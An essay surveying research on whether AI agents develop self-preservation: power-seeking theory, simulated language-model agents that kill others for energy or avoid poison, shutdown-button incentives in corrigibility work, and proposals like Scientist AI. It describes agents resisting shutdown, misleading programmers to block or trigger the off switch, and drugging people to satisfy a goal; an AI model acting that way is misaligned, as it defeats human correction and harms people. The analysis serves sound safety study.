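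The hardest condition to accept is that every assignment of rewards counts equally, because a hospital doesn't choose its robot's reward at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful behaviour.

Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also warns that the best policy doesn't always seek power, meaning the ability to achieve many different goals. In one small example, one action led to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3 on his measure) but was the best choice only a third of the time. This can happen because an option with a higher average value across all goals can still be the wrong choice for most of them.

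Turner later raised a more basic doubt about applying the theory to trained systems. On TurnTrout, he argues that a reward function does not specify an agent's goal. In training, rewards change the network in ways that strengthen some behaviors. A robot rewarded for collecting cans might simply acquire a habit of approaching shiny objects, without any goal of collecting as many cans as possible. Turner therefore distinguishes the probability that an agent learns to seek power from the probability that seeking power is optimal, which is the only one the counting result covers.

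Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to extend the argument to trained agents in 2023. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. Under this assumption, if the cleaning robot has learned to stop when someone presses a red button and then encounters a blue one in a new building, we can't predict from its training how it will respond to the blue button. Thorstad finds this implausible, because trained models carry what they have learned over to similar cases. He says that a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino snake either. This is a strong objection to the assumption, but it is less reassuring about situations very unlike the training.

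### Language models that can starve

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents run by eight language models into a simulated world of 30 × 30 cells. An agent used two units of energy when it moved and one when it stayed put, gained 50 by reaching food, and died when its energy ran out. Agents could share energy, reproduce, or kill one another and take the victim's energy. The prompt included these rules but no instruction to stay alive.

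In one test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere, so killing the other agent could only postpone death unless help arrived. The researchers repeated the test with one sentence added to the prompt, telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

In another test, an agent received a prompt to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. The route was safe in some trials and crossed a poison zone in others, and the prompt included a warning that the agent would die soon after stepping on the poison. The table gives the percentage of trials in which agents attacked or complied.

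| Model | Attacked, standard prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Went for treasure, safe route | Went for treasure, poison route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 100 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 50 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
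| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 100 | 83 |

Masumori and Ikegami describe the attacks as evidence of "genuine survival instincts". But five of the eight models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83% of trials with the standard prompt. They also warn that larger models are more aggressive, yet GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 didn't attack at all. In the treasure test, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always followed their instructions and entered the poison.

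The samples also appear to be small. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. That would mean GPT-4o's attacks fell from five trials to one. If the extra sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about 8% of the time. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

In a separate test with plenty of food, GPT-4.1 mini's agents settled near the food once they had enough energy, much as a homeostatic agent would. GPT-4o's agents kept exploring, which a shortage of food can't explain.

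### Reasoning, imitation or the prompt?

An agent might avoid death because it has worked out that it must stay alive to finish a task. This could explain the treasure test, since an agent that dies on the way can't collect anything. The three models that always complied made only about half as much progress north on the poison route as on the safe one, so they may have died before reaching the treasure. If so, an agent that refused to cross may have judged the task impossible rather than put survival ahead of it. This reasoning doesn't explain the attacks well, though, because the agents in that test had no task.

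Masumori and Ikegami favour imitation as the explanation. People's writing is full of reasoning about how to stay alive, and a model that learns to predict this writing may reproduce that reasoning when it reads that its energy is low. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) gives some support to the idea that text can have this effect. It describes models trained on examples that treat continued operation as worth preserving, then tested in 36 new scenarios. In one conversation, a trained model clearly argued for its own continuation, but didn't refuse or deceive anyone. The examples were meant to teach this behaviour, so they can't show how much of it models pick up from ordinary text.

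The prompt could also produce the behaviour. In the foraging world, it told agents that they could die and that they could kill others for energy, and it asked for their "thoughts and feelings". The researchers think GPT-4o attacked less with the "game" version of the prompt because its original attacks came from a real survival instinct rather than game-playing. It is at least as likely that the model was continuing a different kind of story in each version. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked equally often with both prompts, so the wording can't fully explain every model's behaviour.

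More experiments could help separate these explanations. If an agent protects itself only to finish a task, it should stop once the task is finished or another agent is ready to take over. If it is imitating people, it may protect itself even with nothing left to do, and training on different text should change how often it does so. If the prompt causes the behaviour, describing the same rules neutrally should make it disappear.

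### Would a capable agent derive the goal of surviving?

Language models have avoided shutdown in several other tests, although Thorstad notes that clearer instructions reduced or eliminated this in some cases. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) reports that researchers have interpreted such behaviour as a way of completing a task, not as evidence of self-awareness. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) warns that a model's choice to keep running doesn't show a motive to preserve itself.

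Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, goes further and argues that a sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realise that it has to survive to do what people ask of it. Even if nobody gives it the goal of surviving, "it will derive this goal", he told Quanta Magazine for *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (April 2026). In a 2025 lecture, he said that a chatbot in one test really didn't want to be shut down.

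Quanta replies that the researchers had told that chatbot to achieve its goal at all costs, and had given it information that pointed to a way of avoiding replacement. This is a good reason not to conclude that the chatbot spontaneously wanted to live. It doesn't refute Hinton's argument about subgoals, because being told to achieve a goal at all costs is not the same as being told to survive. The chatbot may still have inferred, with a lot of help, that it had to keep running to achieve its goal.

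Computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta that people don't work the way Hinton's argument assumes. Someone going for coffee doesn't first gather all the world's resources or make sure that nobody can stop them, though they do look before crossing the road. People limit how far they go to protect themselves for the sake of a coffee because they care about other things too, which fits Thorstad's point about having many goals. Mitchell also thinks that fluent language makes chatbots seem to have desires. She still sees a danger in giving them access to things like bank accounts, since a system that is only playing a role could do real damage.

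Di Paolo objects that survival can't be a subgoal at all. He told Quanta that a machine would care about its survival only if it had to keep its own body in existence, as a cell does, and that such a machine would put its existence before anyone's task. He may be right about caring, but Hinton's argument depends only on the machine acting to stay on. If the coffee robot blocks its off switch, the person trying to turn it off has the same problem whether or not the robot cares.

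The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* (March 2026), doesn't expect AI systems to develop a self-preservation instinct unless people let them evolve through blind natural selection. He could be right even if some agents work out that they need to stay switched on, because reaching that conclusion by inference is different from having an instinct.

### Could competition select for self-preservation?

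Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that AI systems are already undergoing something close to natural selection. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, sets out his argument before disputing it. Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that some survive and reproduce better than others because of their traits, and that offspring inherit those traits. AI systems differ, companies keep some and drop others, and new systems inherit features from old ones. Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish, power-seeking systems.

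Selection of this kind doesn't require anyone to want the result. Suppose a market starts with equal numbers of two types of agent, and each month customers discontinue 10% of the remaining agents of the first type and 5% of the second. After a year, 28% of the first type and 54% of the second remain, so the second makes up about 66% of the survivors. If companies base their next agents on the survivors, whatever kept those agents in use will spread.

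If customers kept the second type because it was more useful, selection favours usefulness, but if they kept it because it was hard to remove, selection favours something closer to self-preservation. Boudry and Friederich think AI development so far resembles dog breeding, in which people decide which animals reproduce and have often chosen obedient ones. Human control means that selfishness is not the default result, but it doesn't guarantee safety. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army might select for lethal machines.

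Hendrycks could answer that competition weakens this control, because companies may give up oversight to beat their rivals. Boudry and Friederich point out that aviation became safer in a competitive market, helped by regulation and by customers who care about safety. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, because it has far more uses and its engineers understand less about how it works. They also agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems began to copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing power and money, selection could produce machines that aggressively resist being switched off.

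A selfish system that knew how people were selecting systems could hide its selfishness from them. Boudry and Friederich answer that this objection assumes the system is already selfish, so it can't explain where the selfishness came from. Their reply is fair against an argument based on selection alone, but the system might have acquired selfishness from human text, or worked out that it needed to stay on to reach some other goal. Selection would then only have to preserve the selfishness.

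## Would building in a survival drive make agents more dangerous or safer?

The coffee robot protects itself only so that it can deliver coffee, so it gains nothing by blocking the switch after its last delivery. Now suppose engineers also give it a reward of 0.01 for every step it stays on, with a discount factor of 0.99. Staying on is then worth 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, as much as the cup of coffee, even after the last delivery. If someone is about to switch the robot off for good, it gains by stopping them whenever doing so loses it less than 1 in other reward.

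The two kinds of agent also respond differently to being replaced. A robot whose only goal is to reduce infections in the hospital should let a machine that does the job better replace it, whereas a robot with a drive to survive loses by being replaced, however good the new machine is. But both robots have a reason to keep operating during a fifty-year task that nobody else can do.

A reward for keeping the battery charged doesn't necessarily have this effect, because the homeostatic formula has no term for death. But if engineers add a penalty for terminal states to keep the robot from falling down lift shafts, the penalty will also apply to permanent shutdown. They would have to exempt the off switch, which is difficult to do.

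### Accepting the off switch

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with outside correction. At a minimum, it lets its programmers change it or turn it off, and doesn't deceive or manipulate them. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and makes sure any new agents it builds are corrigible too.

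"Corrigibility" studies a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should do its normal job until someone presses the button, then shut down. It should have no incentive to prevent or cause the press, and any agents it builds should obey the button too.

The obvious design gives the agent one reward for doing its job if nobody presses the shutdown button, and another for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the job is worth 10 and there is a 20% chance that somebody presses the button. The agent can mislead its programmers to ensure that they don't press it, or to ensure that they do. If the agent misleads them and then does the job, the job is worth 9 instead of 10. The table shows the agent's expected reward.

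| Reward for shutting down | Leaves the button alone | Prevents the press | Causes the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 20 | 12 | 9 | 20 |

The agent does best by preventing the press when the reward is 0 and by causing it when the reward is 20. Soares and colleagues proved general versions of both results. They warn that an agent that gains from the press might deliberately cause harm to get people to switch it off.

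A reward of 10 removes both incentives in this example, but an agent that gains nothing either way also has no reason to repair a broken button. Soares and colleagues could not show that any design met all their requirements. Nayebi (2026) still starts from the same requirements, and describes corrigibility as a more neutral target than specifying everything people value.

A survival drive gives the agent a reason to prevent shutdown, even with the shutdown reward at 10. If staying on is worth another 10, the agent can expect 18 if it leaves the button alone and 19 if it prevents the press. The engineers could raise the shutdown reward to 20, but they would then be giving the agent a drive to keep running while also rewarding it for stopping. They would also have to keep adjusting the reward as the agent found ways to survive longer.

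Soares and colleagues would rather build an agent that never has an incentive to resist correction than rely on penalties for bad behaviour. They compare such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. By that standard, a survival drive would be a mistake because it would give the agent a reason to resist.

Research Money's *AI development is like speeding in a car* reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, worries about a "dominant" self-preservation goal. But even a weak survival drive can make resistance worthwhile if the agent would lose almost nothing by resisting, as might be true of an agent much more capable than the people around it.

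A survival drive could make it easier to correct an agent by changing its task. If an agent valued only its survival, an engineer could switch its task from infections to cans without taking away anything it valued. An agent that valued only low infections would lose a great deal from the same change. The survival-driven agent might also accept being switched off overnight if it expected to restart with its memory intact. But it would still have a reason to resist permanent shutdown or the removal of the drive itself.

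### Could a vulnerable agent be safer?

Christov-Moore and colleagues think agents with a stake in their own survival could be easier to trust. They describe several ways this might happen, and the case for each looks different if the agent becomes far stronger than the people around it.

Christov-Moore and colleagues expect a mortal agent to be cautious about anything it can't undo, because no later learning can repair the damage. Such an agent should turn down a gamble with a high reward if losing would close off its future. This is plausible when the agent's own options are at risk, but if a cleaning robot ruins a hospital's only stock of a vaccine, patients may suffer permanent harm while the robot keeps all its options. They also treat entering a terminal state as infinitely irreversible, so the same caution gives the agent a reason to avoid permanent shutdown. A weak agent might still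 comply because a fight with people could destroy it, but a much stronger agent would risk little by resisting.

They argue that agents would have reason to care about others they depend on. A robot that relies on a technician for repairs has a reason to keep the technician healthy, and cooperation can give both of them more options than conflict. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that an agent might come to treat reliable partners as extensions of itself. They limit the argument to agents that depend on one another enough, so it doesn't cover a robot that can make its own spare parts and no longer needs the technician. Farmers looked after their working horses but kept far fewer once they had tractors. Being treated as part of the agent doesn't protect a partner much either, since people control their own hands and will lose one to save their lives.

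Shared distress is more promising, because it doesn't depend on people being useful. If a patient's pain disturbs the robot's own internal balance, the robot has a reason to relieve that pain, however strong the robot is. But it may have easier ways to reduce the disturbance than helping, such as sedating the patient. Soares and colleagues give a similar example, in which an AI told to maximise people's inner satisfaction works out which drugs produce the most satisfaction. It then resists being turned off, because that would stop it drugging people.

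Finally, an agent with a body needs its surroundings to stay in working order in a way that software without a body does not. But machines and people need different things. A robot needs electricity, cooling and spare parts, not crops or drinking water, and damp air that is harmless to people can corrode it. A powerful robot could therefore improve its surroundings for itself while making them worse for everyone else.

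Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that "an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction", but argue that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable ones may accept correction because they share people's priorities. They don't test either claim. Their comparison also leaves out systems that have neither a stake in the world nor the power to reshape it.

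An agent under pressure to survive might find a way to do so without caring for people, even if caring for them would help. In Shkolnikov's *Artificial Id*, selection first produced a constant backward push instead of the steering he expected.

### When one agent fed another

In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) tested whether agents that regulate themselves will help one another. They based their simulation on capuchin monkeys, which sometimes share food through a mesh.

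One agent had food and its partner did not. Each agent's energy was either high or low. At every step, high energy had a 10% chance of becoming low, and it stayed low until that agent ate. The agent with food could eat or pass food to its partner. A run lasted at most 2,000 steps and failed if either agent went ten steps with low energy.

The researchers varied whether the agent could observe its partner's energy, and whether the partner's need entered its own drive. When it did, the drive was

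D = D(own) + 0.5 × D(partner)

| Observes partner's energy | Partner's need in own drive | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
| No | Yes | Passed food often, whether or not the partner needed it |
| Yes | Yes | Passed food mainly when the partner was low |

Once the partner's need was part of the agent's own drive, the agent used its observations of that need to decide when to help. Observing the need alone did not make it help.

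The weight of 0.5 determines how much the partner's need counts towards an agent's drive. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) calculate each agent's need with a formula that gives about 3.00 when energy is low and 0.05 when it is high. When both agents are hungry, an agent therefore lowers its drive by about 2.94 if it eats and by half that if it feeds its partner, so eating brings the greater immediate relief. If engineers chose a weight of 2 instead, feeding the partner would bring more immediate relief than eating.

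The food-sharing game only partly tests Christov-Moore and colleagues' argument. The run ended if the partner starved, but the reward included no penalty for this, so the agent had little selfish reason to keep its partner alive. An agent that planned for its own long-term survival might feed a partner it needed.

Another of Yoshida and Man's simulations comes closer. Both agents could move around and collect food, but an agent that ran very low on energy couldn't move until its partner fed it. Each also had a 1-in-2,000 chance per step of an accident that left it in the same state. Each agent therefore stood to benefit from having a healthy partner to rescue it, yet they didn't learn to help unless their drives were linked. Accidents were rare, so this benefit may have been too far in the future to affect what they learned.

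Christov-Moore and colleagues cite the 2025 paper in support of their view, as a case of the "self" expanding to include others, but the researchers created that expansion by adding the partner to the formula. Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite an earlier simulation, in which an agent that sought variety gave up some of its own freedom so that a pet could move more. The designers had likewise included the pet in the agent's representation, so the pet's movements could add to the variety the agent was seeking. These results are good evidence that engineers can build in a simple form of care, and they count against the idea that care will emerge unaided from self-preservation.

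If engineers have to add the partner's needs to the agent's drive, they could also leave out the agent's own needs. A robot driven only by patients' needs would have a reason to care for them without valuing its own survival.

A defender could answer that an agent needs a body of its own to understand what others need. The 2025 paper gives this some support. Its agents learned how their own energy levels produced outward signs, a little like facial expressions, and then used this to infer a partner's energy from its signs. But both agents had the same built-in link between energy and expression. A robot could infer little about what a patient's grimace means from its own low battery, and it could learn this from patients' reports instead.

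### Needs that can be satisfied

Roland Pihlakas, an AI safety researcher, has argued for applying homeostasis to AI systems' tasks by giving the systems several needs that they can satisfy, rather than quantities to increase without limit. For example, a robot told to collect as many surgical masks as possible never has enough, but one told to keep 40 in the cupboard has no reason to collect more once it has them. If it must also keep the ward at 21 degrees, extra masks won't make up for a cold ward.

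Such a target removes some reasons for extreme plans, but not all. A robot designed to be as certain as possible that there are 40 masks might keep recounting them or lock everyone out of the cupboard. If it has to keep 40 there indefinitely, it also has a reason to stay switched on.

In 2025, Pihlakas and a colleague tested language models on simple simulated tasks with targets of this kind. The models often did well at first, but some later pushed a quantity far past its target or pursued one goal and neglected the others, and they usually didn't recover. A bounded goal in a prompt therefore doesn't guarantee bounded behaviour. But the models were managing simulated quantities, so the tests don't show how they would behave with a limited drive to keep themselves running.

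A survival drive is much harder to satisfy than a drive to keep a battery charged, because a battery can be full but surviving today doesn't guarantee surviving tomorrow. An engineer could set a limit, for example by rewarding the robot for staying on for 30 days but no longer. The robot would then have no reason of its own to resist shutdown on day 31, though it might still resist on day 12. The limit would also weaken the case for including the drive at all, because the drive couldn't motivate learning after day 30.

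### Giving the agent care for people

Hinton expects capable agents to want to stay alive whatever their designers do, so he wants them to care about people as well. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed giving AI systems "maternal instincts". He said a baby controlling its mother was the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He didn't know how engineers could give AI systems these instincts.

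In terms of Yoshida and Man's formula, he wants a very large weight on other people's needs. That addresses the main weakness of dependence, since a mother's care for her baby doesn't depend on the baby being useful. But a mother doesn't let her baby decide everything. An agent that cared about its patients and believed they would die without it would have a reason to refuse to be switched off, and it might be wrong about what they needed.

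This approach limits continued development only slightly. People's needs are varied and keep changing, so an agent that tried to meet them would have plenty to learn, although it would have to forgo experiments that might hurt someone. It would also have to keep caring about people through years of learning, and neither the analogy with mothers nor Yoshida and Man's short simulations show how to ensure that.

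### Should AI have goals at all?

At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, Bengio said that AI should make predictions without having any goal. LeCun disagreed in a post around that time, which *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), a personal blog, reproduces. He thinks no system can do anything useful without an objective, and he wants systems that "can do nothing else but fulfilling the goals we give them", within guardrails that they must obey.

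LeCun had left Meta the year before to found a company that aims to build systems of this kind. According to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he thinks an agent needs a world model, which predicts the consequences of its actions. An agent with such a model could compare plans, discard those that break a guardrail, and choose the best of the rest. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he considers such systems safe by construction and compares their risk to that of air travel, which careful engineering and regulation have made safe.

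Since the guardrails are part of how the agent chooses, it can't break them to get more reward, as it could if they were only penalties. But they work only if the designers have described what to avoid and the world model predicts it correctly. If the robot's model doesn't predict that a plan will cut power to the ward, a guardrail against cutting the power won't stop it. An agent that keeps developing will often be in situations where nobody has checked its predictions.

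LeCun's agents could not choose their own final goals, but they could still keep learning if people gave them a broad enough objective, such as making as much learning progress as possible within the guardrails. The guardrails would also prevent some experiments, including some harmless ones.

Bengio wants to start with a system, called Scientist AI, that has no preferences about what happens in the world. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), he compares it to the laws of physics, which predict what will happen without favouring any outcome. Its training data would distinguish verified facts from unverified claims, so users could ask what the system itself takes to be true, rather than what a person would be likely to say. For example, it could learn that many people have written that machines fear being switched off, without treating that as a fact about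 itself.

LeCun's objection is partly about the word "objective". Accurate prediction is a training objective, but a system can get better at predicting whether a ward will flood without preferring that it stay dry. So Bengio's system could have what LeCun calls an objective without having what Bengio calls a goal. But comparing the system to physics doesn't show whether training would reliably produce it.

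LeCun and Bengio also explain the dangers of present systems differently. In his post, LeCun says language models are unsafe because they have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a post from September 2026, Bengio agrees that imitation is part of the problem, because people write in pursuit of goals and the models pick up those patterns. But developers then use reinforcement learning to train the models to complete tasks and please human raters, and he says a model trained this way later behaves as if it were still pursuing those rewards. Bengio thinks self-preservation can arise from this training as an instrumental goal, with imitation perhaps reinforcing it. LeCun's description fits the imitation stage of training better than the reinforcement learning stage.

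Scientist AI would limit continued development the most. Bengio describes it as a theoretical scientist that tries to understand data but plans no experiments. It could read about a hospital corridor, but it couldn't push the door to find out what controls the light. It could predict what would happen if someone else pushed it, and learn from the result, but people or another system would have to choose the test. It would therefore stop learning about the world if nobody supplied new data.

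Fortune (2026) reports that Bengio sees the predictor as a base for more capable systems and as an independent check on agents that have goals. For instance, it might estimate the chance that a cleaning robot's next action would injure someone, and a separate rule could block the action if the chance was too high. The robot could keep exploring under that check. If engineers instead let the predictor choose its own experiments, they would recover some of what its design gives up, but they would also have to decide what it should aim for and how to keep it from resisting when they try to stop it.
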